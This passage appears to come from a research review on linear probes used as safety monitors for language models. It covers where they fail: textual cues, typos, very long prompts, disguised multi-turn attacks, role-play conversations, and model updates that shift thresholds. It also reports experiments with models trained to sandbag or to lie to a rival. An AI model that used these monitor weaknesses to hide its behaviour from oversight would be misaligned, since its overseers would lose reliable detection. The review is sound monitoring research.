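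Surface evidence can also help probes detect a model's own behaviour. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026), a workshop paper, studies probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. In many tests of such probes, the system prompt or the model's written reasoning states what the model is doing. Filtering out this text lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points across settings. The paper also tests models trained to show the behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the probe's AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 on unfiltered text, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. The extra training could have changed these models' activations in other ways, so the filtering results, which don't depend on them, are better evidence that the probes were using the text.

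*The Illusion of Intent* reports a more extreme result for malicious prompts, with AUROC falling from 1.0 to below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed. A value so far below chance means that the edited prompts still contained a strong cue, but it now misled the probe. The result supports the claim that the original probe relied on particular words, but it doesn't show that the activations lacked information about intent.

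### Do models represent harm separately from refusal?

The activations do seem to represent harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, just before the model replies. They focused on cases where the model's behaviour didn't match the request, such as harmful instructions it accepted or harmless ones it refused.

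At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to those for other harmful requests. Just before the reply, they were closer to those for other accepted requests. Activations for harmless requests that the model refused were closer to those for other harmless requests at the end of the instruction, and to those for other refused requests just before the reply. The earlier activations therefore seem to reflect the request, while the later ones seem to reflect what the model is about to do.

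Zhao and colleagues used steering to further separate harmfulness from refusal. They took a direction for each and found that adding either to the model's activations on a harmless request made the model refuse it. They then appended a question about whether the request could cause harm and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering with the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering with the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

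This is evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than trigger a refusal, since a push towards refusal would not explain the answer "Certainly". The second half of the test is weaker evidence. In a discussion of the work, the researchers acknowledge that the refusal direction may act fairly shallowly, by making words typical of refusals more likely. "No" is such a word, so the refusal direction could keep the model answering "No" regardless of what it represents about harm.

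Mishra and colleagues confirmed the difference between the two positions with prompts that one model in a pair refused and the other answered. They measured how closely each model's harm score followed its decision, on a scale where 0 means the scores don't indicate which model refused. The value was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 just before the reply. For comparison, the model's probability of starting its reply with a refusal scored 0.45.

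The harmfulness representation worked less well as a detector, so a direction can evidently influence a model's judgement of harm without being a reliable way to measure it. Zhao and colleagues had proposed Latent Guard, which checks whether an activation is more similar to the average harmful or the average harmless one. They found it comparable to or better than Llama Guard 3 on several kinds of jailbreak. In the later tests on reworded prompts, Latent Guard had a median AUROC of only 0.62 at the end of the instruction, and Llama Guard 3 did better in all 15 models.

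Latent Guard's AUROC rose to 0.779 when it read the activations just before the reply. At the models' own false-alarm rates, it caught 44% of the harmful prompts, while the models refused 32%. But much of this gain came from replies that refused or avoided the request in words the researchers' automatic check missed. Of 135 replies that the check counted as answers to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. The probe was mostly detecting whether a model was about to refuse, so it could make the same mistakes as the model.

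This could also explain some results in Fomin's leave-one-out tests. Moving the Llama probe from the end of the user's message to the last token before the reply raised the share caught from 43% to 65% on HarmBench and from 91% to 98% on AdvBench, but lowered it from 71% to 29% on emails containing hidden instructions. The model may have been about to refuse the openly harmful requests but handle the emails as usual.

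A probe trained on harmful requests may therefore have learned to detect phrasing, alarming words, the model's plan to refuse, or harm itself, and its accuracy on inputs like its training data would be similar in each case. Even a probe that uses the harmfulness representation may not cover every kind of harm. In a post about their work, Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions vary across risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. A probe trained on requests about weapons, for example, might be less sensitive to fraud.

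## Changes of wording, prompt format and context

Rewording a statement may damage the model's representation of truth as well as the fit of an existing probe. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested for damage to the representation by fitting new probes on the altered text.

### Refitting truth probes on altered statements

Haller and colleagues made several altered versions of each of four datasets, one of simple true and false statements and three of questions with right and wrong answers. Some versions had one to five typos, or stray punctuation marks every 5 to 25 characters. Others were negated, machine-translated into French or Spanish, or rewritten in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). For each version and each of ten models, they trained and tested linear probes and small neural networks on the activation at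 the final token. They also measured P(True), the probability the model assigns to "correct" rather than "incorrect" when asked about a statement.

To compare such different alterations on one scale, they used perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to the model. For a text of N tokens, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

where P is the probability the model gives to each token uᵢ after reading the earlier ones. If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, versions with higher perplexity contained word sequences that were rarer in that data (a correlation of −0.69).

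Haller and colleagues then fitted a straight line to AUROC against average perplexity. For linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, the slope was −0.46 on the simple statements, −0.42 on TruthfulQA, −0.87 on OpenBookQA and −1.89 on MMLU exam questions. The neural networks had similar slopes, and those for P(True) ranged from −0.64 to −1.95. These slopes are hard to convert into lost AUROC because the paper describes them as standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor can't fall below −1.

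The decline also occurred for facts the model knew. On MMLU questions the model had answered correctly in their original form, the slope for the neural network was −0.67, compared with −0.53 for all questions. But the model may not have been able to answer the altered versions. A typo in a name can remove the information needed to judge a statement, and the drop in P(True) suggests that the model's own judgements got worse too.

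Negation was an exception. It lowered P(True) but changed neither perplexity nor the AUROC of the activation probes. Haller and colleagues conclude that earlier failures on negated statements, such as those Levinstein and Herrmann found, came from the trained probes and not from the model's representations. However, a probe trained only on negated statements has an easier task than one that must handle both affirmative and negated statements. Even if the model had not processed the "not" and its activations showed only that Paris is in France, the new probe could learn reversed weights and correctly classify "Paris is not in France" as false.

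Translation into French and Spanish lowered AUROC more than the small rise in perplexity would predict. Perplexity may have risen so little because the model splits French and Spanish words into more tokens and can easily predict the later ones. Low perplexity therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe will work.

Gemma-3 models also had slopes close to zero. For some of their linear probes, both the slope and its standard error were 0.00, as expected if the probe was at chance throughout. Haller and colleagues excluded a small Llama model from their comparison of model sizes for a similar reason. Its AUROC was only 0.59 on unaltered statements, so it had little room to fall.

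Robustness also varied by topic. Probes had an AUROC of about 0.8 on both sociology and high-school world history, but the slope was −0.57 for sociology and −2.04 for history. The history texts were about ten times as long as the sociology texts, and the other topics with very long texts also had steep slopes.

These results show that truth became harder to read at one position and layer. Haller and colleagues chose the layer that worked best on the original statements, so the information may have moved elsewhere. They also acknowledge that the alterations are artificial, since few users put a punctuation mark after every fifth character. Natural rewording would be a better test but is hard to automate without changing the meaning.

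### How far the effect of a typo reaches

A typo mainly affects activations close to it. David and colleagues replaced single letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard and measured how far the activations rotated in three models. At the typo, the average rotation was 43 to 56 degrees. For comparison, activations at the end of two unrelated prompts in Llama typically differ by about 35 degrees. Ten tokens after the typo, the rotation had fallen to less than 15% of its initial size.

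This helps explain why the share of malicious messages their probe caught fell 12 points after a few typos were added. The probe read only the last token of the message, and most of the typos were near the end. Probes that used every token lost at most 0.5 points. But when David and colleagues put a typo in every second word, a neural network that averaged over all tokens lost 16.8 points. Probes that gave more weight to certain tokens, or used only the highest-scoring ones, lost just under 4.

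Another remedy was to add a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message and train the probe on activations from the end of that text. The same typos then reduced performance by only 0.6 points. Haller and colleagues' probes also used activations from the final token, so some of the lost information about truth might have been recoverable a few tokens later.

### From short prompts to very long ones

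Averaging over many tokens makes a probe less sensitive to local disturbances, but it can also hide a local signal. Kramár and colleagues found this problem in their probes for cyberattack requests. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and set every probe's threshold using only short prompts. They then tested the probes on requests placed before, after or between large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

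| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of linear scores | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights (attention) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Trained with attention, then used with maxima | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest average over any ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

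The plain average fails on long prompts, as an invented example shows. Suppose each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request scores 4 and every other token scores −1. In a 100-token prompt, the average is 1.5, well above a threshold of zero. In a 900,000-token prompt, it is about −0.9997, compared with −1 for a harmless prompt. Moving the threshold wouldn't help, because the average scores of harmless prompts differ from one another by far more than 0.0003.

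With learned weights, the problem still occurs, but only in longer prompts. If each token of the request has 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, the request makes up 99.9% of the total weight in the short prompt but only about 5% in the long one.

Taking the maximum solves this problem, since the highest token score is 4 in both prompts. But a long harmless prompt has many more tokens that could score highly by chance. If one harmless token in a million exceeds the threshold, and these errors are independent, the probe will flag 0.01% of harmless 100-token prompts and 59% of harmless 900,000-token ones. Taking the highest average over any ten-token window reduces the influence of a single odd token, and a request of ordinary length can still fill the window. Training on long prompts worked about as well, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

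A better way of combining token scores can't help if the scores are wrong. The ten-token probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, and 42% of those that another model had rewritten as stories. If a probe's training data contains no disguised attacks, the probe may give every token in such an attack a low score, so the maximum will be low too. Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes need varied training data as well as a suitable design. Their training set had 1,928 short attacks but only 41 that took several turns, which may partly explain the misses.

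### Asking the model to classify the input

Text added after a message moves the reading point away from a typo, but it can also have other effects. David and Fomin tested whether its content matters. In one version, they told the model to begin its reply with "Input is" followed by "malicious" or "benign". In others, they used the meaningless classes A and B, asked about grammar or length, told the model to read carefully, or stated that the ocean covers most of the planet. They trained a new probe for each version and tested it on datasets left out of training. To measure AUROC, they compared the malicious prompts in each of nine datasets with the same pool of harmless prompts.

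The table shows the average change in AUROC, in hundredths, compared with adding no text.

| Added text | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| Instruction to read carefully | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Classify by length | −1.6 | +3.1 | +1.2 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +2.7 | +1.2 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +3.2 | +0.6 |

The meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as the real ones on Llama and Gemma. On Llama, for example, AUROC on HarmBench rose from 0.809 to 0.900 with A and B and to 0.911 with the real labels. Qwen had less room to improve. The A/B instruction doesn't mention harm, so the probe can't have relied on the model preparing to write "malicious". David and Fomin attribute the better ranking to asking the model for a classification.

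That explanation doesn't fit all the results. Asking Llama to classify by length made the probe worse. The instruction to read carefully had a poor average because of one dataset, on which Llama's AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. On the other eight, it raised AUROC by 1.9 points on average, nearly half the gain from the real labels. For some probes that use every token, even the ocean fact gave more than half the gain of the A/B labels. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from adding any text.

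Real labels were more useful at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-alarm rate, they raised the share of malicious prompts caught on Llama by 19.6 percentage points, while the labels A and B lowered it by 8.4. On Gemma, real labels raised the share by 24.2 points, and A and B raised it by 17.6.

The experiment also shows that what a probe can read from a user's message depends partly on what the model is about to do with that message. In Gemma, the directions that separated malicious from harmless prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.18 across datasets, which rose to 0.90 when the model was asked to classify the prompts. The request may make many properties of the input easier to read, or it may specifically activate what the model learned in safety training. David and Fomin suggest distinguishing these explanations by probing for something unrelated to safety, such as the type of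 task.

Poulis and colleagues found that asking a model to assess whether a statement is correct changes the directions that truth probes learn, and can improve how well the probes transfer between factual tasks. Probe users should therefore keep the prompt format used in training or retest the probe in the new format.

### Conversations that reverse a probe

Earlier turns of a conversation can reverse a probe's ranking even when the question and the prompt format stay the same. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, demonstrated this with Gemma-3-27B. They wrote yes/no questions, added both possible answers to each, and recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". They then trained a linear probe to distinguish factual answers from false ones, using general questions such as whether sound can travel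 through a vacuum. To summarise its performance, they added up the differences between the two answers' scores:

margin = Σ [score(factual answer) − score(false answer)]

A negative margin means that the false answers score higher overall.

Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. The margin became negative on questions the probe hadn't seen. A probe for ethical answers also reversed. Like the truth probes that had learned to detect obedience, these probes might have been tracking the expected answer. The researchers therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data, with labels that still followed the facts, and used the resulting direction in their main experiments.

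This new direction also reversed in some conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma did not generate either conversation; the researchers inserted the text as if it had. The margin stayed positive for general questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

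The model's answers changed in a similar way. Its accuracy on general factual questions fell only from 99% to 95% in each conversation, but it fell from 86% to 36% on questions about consciousness and from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras. The correct answers about consciousness are open to dispute, but the chakra questions were meant to be less ambiguous.

Further tests suggest that the model's role matters more than the topic. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories on unusual topics had much less effect than the conversations. After the chakra conversation, one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies partly reversed the change, but the margin stayed negative. Lampinen and colleagues therefore interpret the changes as role-play rather than lasting changes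 in what the model knows.

The effect of steering could also reverse. A direction that pushed the model towards "Yes" on chakra questions in an empty prompt pushed it towards "No" after the chakra conversation, though steering kept its usual effect in the consciousness conversation. The study covered only a few conversations. Its main probes read activations after the answer had already appeared, so it can't show that those activations caused the model's answers.

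### Has the model lost track of the truth?

A model can still represent the facts when a probe's scores reverse. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) tested this in a simple game. The prompt states whether a flag is 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. After reward training, a Gemma-2 model lied to the rival every time. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, while one trained on both kinds scored 1.000.

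The first probe could again have learned the expected answer, which is always the true one with allies. The second had about twice as many training examples, and its case was easy because the prompt stated the answer outright. Still, the activations clearly contained the information when the first probe failed. Lampinen and colleagues' negative margins likewise show that the activations they tested still distinguished factual answers from false ones, though in reverse order.

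Jayabahu also found that retraining a probe for each prompt can exaggerate the differences between prompts. He gave a Llama model 14 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. When he retrained the probe on ally conversations for each version, its AUROC on rival conversations ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. With a single fixed probe, the range was only 0.875 to 1.000. This problem is less likely to affect the results of Haller and colleagues, who tested each probe on the same kind of text it was trained on.

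Prompting a model to play a character doesn't always reverse a truth probe's output. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) prompted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin. They compared two kinds of statement now known to be false: those the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an ether, and those the character would have rejected. The model adopted the characters' identities in all its test answers, but its truth representation changed little. For every character, though, the prompt shifted that representation in favour of the believed statements relative to the rejected ones.

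The two studies found movement in the same direction but of different sizes. Part of the difference may come from where the probes read activations. Lampinen and colleagues used the assistant's answer to a question, where activations might also reflect whether the answer suits the assistant's current role. Sturgeon and colleagues used the end of a statement in the user's message. They got similar results with the statement in the assistant's turn, though it still didn't answer a question. The conversations also showed the assistant making the false claims itself, which may have a stronger effect than a description of a character.

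## Model size, post-training and model updates

Larger models have usually learned more facts and may represent them more abstractly, so a truth direction fitted on one subject might be more likely to work on another. Marks and Tegmark proposed this in 2023 after comparing Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

### Truth directions in larger models

Marks and Tegmark's clearest example uses two datasets of 1,980 statements each, "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", with numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine written as words. They plotted the first two principal components of the activations. In the smallest model, statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true statements separated from false ones in both datasets, but in opposite directions. In the largest model, they separated in the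 same direction in both datasets.

A feature that only correlates with truth would explain the reversal. For example, the activations might encode whether the first number is larger. That matches truth in the "larger" statements and falsehood in the "smaller" ones, so a probe trained on the "larger" statements could fail completely on the "smaller" ones. In the largest model, a feature closer to truth itself seems to be more prominent.

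The probes also transferred better in larger models, on average across the datasets they were not trained on. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy with every fitting method Marks and Tegmark used. The largest model also represents more than how likely a text is. For negated translations, the probability it assigned to a statement had a correlation of −0.89 with truth, and probes trained to recognise likely text did worse than chance on datasets of this kind.

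The steering results are more mixed. From the 13-billion- to the 70-billion-parameter model, the effect of the logistic-regression direction from the city data rose from 0.13 to 0.55, on a scale where 1 means the model treats false statements as true. The effect of the difference-of-means direction fell from 0.77 to 0.58. The fitting method therefore mattered less in the larger model.

Later evidence on negation partly supports the effect of size. By the lenient standard of Bao and colleagues, probes failed on all six topics in the smallest Llama-2 model but succeeded on four in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and five in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 base model. But probes did as well in the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 as in the older 13-billion-parameter model, so general capability may matter more than size.

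The choice of layer complicates all these comparisons. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations in early layers. The two directions were at right angles in later layers and eventually aligned. Poulis and colleagues saw a similar change in a smaller model, and found that the best layer differs between tasks. A smaller model's representations might therefore look less abstract partly because researchers chose too early a layer.

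### Larger models and altered text

Haller and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion about model size when they altered statements with typos, stray punctuation and other changes. The table shows how steeply AUROC fell as the simple true-or-false statements became less probable under each Llama model. A more negative slope means AUROC fell faster.

| Method | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion | 70 billion |
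|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network on activations | −0.45 | −0.43 | −1.53 |
| Linear probe on activations | −0.49 | −0.46 | −0.98 |
| Model's own true-or-false judgement | −0.71 | −0.64 | −0.37 |

On unaltered statements, the probes' AUROC rose slightly with model size, from 0.94 to 0.98. Of the three models, the largest had the most fragile probes on altered statements, even though its own answers were the most robust.

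This is compatible with Marks and Tegmark's finding because the two studies measure different things. Marks and Tegmark tested a fixed probe on clean statements about another subject, which works only if both subjects share a direction. Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version, so the direction could change, and AUROC fell only when truth became harder to read from the activations they used. A large model might represent truth along the same direction for cities and vocabulary, yet no longer represent it clearly at the final token when punctuation breaks up the words.

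The steep slopes for the largest model may also come from the choice of layers. Haller and colleagues tested layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, the eighth from last, and the last. These cover the second half of the 8-billion-parameter model well, since it has 32 layers. The 70-billion-parameter model has 80, so the same choices leave a gap from layer 28 to about layer 72. Bao and colleagues and Ying and colleagues both settled on layer 33, which falls in this gap, for Llama models of this size. The probes may therefore have used layers that were too early or too late, a problem that would not affect the model's own answers.

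Other model families show no similar jump. The neural-network probe's slope went from −0.68 in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model to −0.62 in the 13-billion one, and from −0.07 in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model to −0.17 in the 12-billion one. Neither family included a model close to 70 billion parameters, so these comparisons can't rule out an effect that appears only at that size.

### How much size helps on familiar data

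Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, studied the effect of model size in a much larger experiment, training probes on 20 base models from five families. Their six datasets cover truth, sycophancy, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and hidden instructions. Every dataset consists of pairs that differ only in the words that determine the label. For example, a true statement about someone's service in the United States Army becomes false when "Marine Corps" replaces "Army".

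They define a probe's error as 1 − AUROC. With a million training labels, the error on truth fell from 0.18 in a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters to 0.056 in one with 72 billion. For a model with N billion parameters, the error approximately follows

E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

Each doubling of model size reduces the error by about 14%. The reduction ranged from 7% to 24% in the other model families, and the same kind of law related error to model size on the other five tasks.

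Probes on larger models also need fewer labels. The smallest Qwen model needed about 8,200 to get halfway from chance to its best error, and the largest needed only 240. With D labels, the fitted law is

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N)

With 1,000 labels, it predicts an AUROC of about 0.56 for the smallest model and 0.82 for the largest, a much wider gap than with a million labels. Large models may therefore look better in small probing studies partly because their probes need fewer labels.

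These results concern new examples from the same datasets, so they don't show that probes on larger models transfer better. Truth probes probably improve with model size partly because larger models know more facts. A small model may never have learned, for example, which service a particular person joined. When Wang and colleagues tested harmfulness probes on new datasets, the probes failed at every model size tested, from 4 to 72 billion parameters. The correlation for Gilg and colleagues' preference probe fell more on unfamiliar topics in the larger of their two models, though the models came from different families.

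### Base models and chat models

Post-training can change how well a probe transfers even if the model's size stays the same. Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth, then tested them on sycophantic lying. The probes had an AUROC of 0.74 on the base versions of both the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but only 0.62 on the 70-billion chat version and 0.59 on the 8-billion one. They trained new probes for each version, so the drop doesn't come from reusing the base models' probes on the chat models.

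Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training moves the representation of sycophantic lying away from those of other kinds of falsehood, and suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. Persuasion is another possible explanation, since post-training may make a model more inclined to believe a self-described expert. The test examples may also differ between versions of a model, because which answers count as sycophantic lies depends on how each version responds.

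The result also depends on how strongly the fitting method penalises large weights. Ying and colleagues used a stronger penalty for this comparison than in their main experiments, and the two Qwen models showed the same drop only under the stronger penalty. A stronger penalty favours directions along which activations vary widely, and post-training may have changed those directions more than the others. Even the base models' score of 0.74 is too low for a dependable lie detector.

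Post-training seems to disturb activations less while the model is processing a text than when it is about to answer. *Represented but misread* (2026) tests probes for a text's authorship on base and post-trained models from six families. At the tokens of the text itself, moving a probe from one version to the other narrowed the gap between the two classes by at most 0.15 standard deviations on average at any depth. For a probe with a gap of 2, a reduction of 0.15 would lower AUROC from about 0.92 to 0.90. At the last position before the answer, even newly trained probes did worse after post-training in four of the six families on at least one collection of texts.

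### Frozen probes after an update

A company that replaces its model may keep the old probe and threshold. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) measures how often this damages a probe's ranking. After fine-tuning, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. After quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less numerical precision, it fell that much in 1% to 3% of cases. Probes for private information deteriorated most often, while those that predict whether a model will refuse were fairly stable.

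Other experiments confirm that training a model can damage a probe's ranking of inputs. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning a small Qwen model to refuse harmful requests lowered the AUROC of ordinary probes by about 8 to 10 points. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) studies a model during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. A frozen probe's performance fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Retraining the probe at each stage recovered about half the loss, bringing its performance to 0.792.

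In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) found a different problem, which barely shows up in AUROC. They trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with a publicly released successor, keeping the probe and threshold unchanged. The table shows five of the 18 combinations of update and dataset. Its second column gives the new false-alarm rate divided by the old one, averaged over many random splits of the prompts.

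| Update | Change in false alarms | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | × 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base | × 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned version | × 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last post-training step | × 1.1 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

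The first update raised the false-alarm rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. The last one made the probe miss most harmful prompts, although AUROC fell by less than half a point. Of the nine combinations in the first group, mostly updates from base to instruct models, eight at least doubled the false-alarm rate. In the second group, mostly updates to models that had already been post-trained, two doubled it and one cut it by more than half. The groups also used different prompt formats, so the type of update may not explain the difference.

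AUROC doesn't reflect these failures because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose harmless prompts have scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. An update multiplies every score by 1.2 and adds 0.6. AUROC doesn't change, but the threshold now flags 7.5% of harmless prompts. Adding 0.6 alone would have raised the rate to 4.2%.

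Strict thresholds are especially sensitive to shifts in scores because few harmless inputs score above them to begin with. If scores on harmless inputs rise by half a standard deviation, a 1% false-alarm rate more than triples, while a 5% rate increases about two and a half times. In the experiments, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 combinations with a 1% threshold, and in five with a 5% threshold.

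Shire and Kim's proposed check uses harmless prompts kept from before the update. It compares the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores before (0) and after (1) the update, and estimates the change in false alarms at threshold T as

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The check raises an alarm if the estimated rate has at least doubled or halved. In the example above, G is about 7.5.

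They compared this check with one based on ranking, which flags a case if AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer in the first group, the ranking check caught only 1.9% of the cases where false alarms had at least doubled or halved. The check based on the estimated rate caught 91.8% of these cases and correctly passed 89.8% of the others. A general statistical test for any change in the scores caught 96.6%, but it also flagged nearly half of the others, because many score changes barely affect the false-alarm rate at the threshold.

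Updates that involve safety training may be particularly disruptive. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model on general instructions and, separately, on safety data. After 100 training steps, the false-alarm rate at the worst layer was 1.4 times its target with the general data and 10.5 times its target with one of the safety datasets. A change in activations almost at right angles to the probe's direction can still shift the probe's scores if the change is large. At the probe's chosen layer, the safety training moved the average harmless activation by about 22 standard deviations, and the cosine between this movement and the probe's direction was 0.035. That still amounts to a shift of about 0.8 standard deviations along the probe's direction, compared with roughly 0.02 for the general data.

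Resetting the threshold on the stored harmless prompts brought false alarms back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times their target in the first group, without any new labels. Resetting can't help a probe that ranks harmful and harmless prompts poorly. After the Mistral update in the table's first row, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts at the reset threshold, compared with 40% before the update.

The ranking check is still useful because the estimated-rate check uses only harmless prompts, so it would miss an update that lowered only the scores of harmful prompts. Shire and Kim's probes kept their ranking at the layers chosen for them, but AUROC fell by as much as 0.106 at other layers, and there were large drops after fine-tuning in the other experiments. Detecting such drops requires labelled harmful prompts as well as harmless ones.

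After a model update, a preference probe is harder to check than a probe for harmful prompts. A prompt's harmfulness doesn't depend on the model, but further training may change the model's preferences, so the old utilities used to check the probe may be out of date. Researchers would need new choices from the updated model to tell whether the probe is outdated or the preferences have changed.

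## Preference probes on new topics and under new personas

A preference probe's labels come from a model's choices, which are noisy. The model may choose writing a short story over writing a summary in seven trials out of ten, and its choice may depend on which task comes first in the prompt.

### From choices to utilities

To measure preferences between outcomes, Mazeika and colleagues describe two of them, label them A and B, and ask the model which "implied state of the world" it would prefer. They ask again with the order swapped and record how often each outcome wins. They then fit a Thurstonian model, which treats an outcome's utility as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing A over B is

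P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of 1 between the means gives a probability of 84% if the two variances add up to 1, but only 69% if they add up to 4.

A simpler version gives every option the same variance, which then drops out of the formula:

P(A over B) = Φ(μA − μB)

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a forum post about an earlier stage of Gilg and colleagues' project, uses this version. In an invented example, a model picks a short story over a summary 69% of the time, and the summary over a request for help with fraud 84% of the time. Since Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69 and Φ(1) ≈ 0.84, utilities of 1.5 for the story, 1 for the summary and 0 for the fraud fit both results. They also predict that the model will pick the story over the fraud 93% of the time, because Φ(1.5) ≈ 0.93. If the observed figure is 80%,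 no three utilities can match all the results exactly, so the fitting procedure finds the closest fit.

Adding 10 to all three utilities would leave every prediction unchanged, so zero has no special meaning on this scale. If the model never picks the fraud over anything else, its choices show that the fraud's utility is low but not how low, so its fitted value depends partly on the fitting procedure.

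The forum post used only about 15 comparisons for each of its 10,000 tasks. It chose them with a method from Mazeika and colleagues that favours pairs with few earlier comparisons and similar current utilities, since a pair that the model always decides the same way gives little information about how far apart their utilities are. Repeating the whole procedure three times gave utilities that correlated at 0.94 with the original ones, so random variation between runs only mildly limits how well a probe can perform.

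### Utility probes for described outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and fitted utilities to the choices. Larger models chose more coherently. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model chose x over y, y over z and z over x. The utilities also partly predicted answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

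Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes on three Llama models to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility from the model's activations when it read that outcome alone. They then predicted the model's choices from these values. Accuracy increased with model size. It was close to chance for small models, and for the 70-billion-parameter model it approached the accuracy of utilities fitted directly to the choices.

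Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models contain utility representations. The comparison between model sizes is harder to interpret because the smaller models also made less coherent choices. A probe can't predict utilities that the model's choices barely fit, so the smallest model's poor result may reflect weak preferences more than a failure to represent them linearly. The outcomes also came from a single curated set, and the experiment didn't hold out any type of outcome for testing.

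### Tasks the model goes on to perform

Gilg and colleagues instead measured preferences between tasks. The prompt from the earlier stage, given in the forum post, tells the model to choose one of two tasks and complete it. Its choice therefore has an immediate consequence, unlike a stated preference about physicists discovering a new particle.

Gilg and colleagues used 6,000 prompts from five sources: real ChatGPT conversations, simple instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and prompts that bring values into conflict. They fitted each probe on 4,000 prompts, used 1,000 to set the ridge penalty, and tested the probe on the remaining 1,000. They read activations at the marker that closes the user's message for Gemma-3-27B and at the last token before the reply for Qwen-3.5-122B.

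The utilities come from comparisons between tasks, but the researchers collected the activations by giving the model each task alone, with no alternative and no mention of choosing. A reader of the forum post objected that the probe might detect only which text is likely to come up next in the answer, a signal that a model choosing between two tasks might produce without valuing either. The post's author replied that the probe is never applied to two tasks together. That rules out a signal created by the comparison, but not a feature of single prompts, such as how readily the model would start on the task, which could also predict what it picks.

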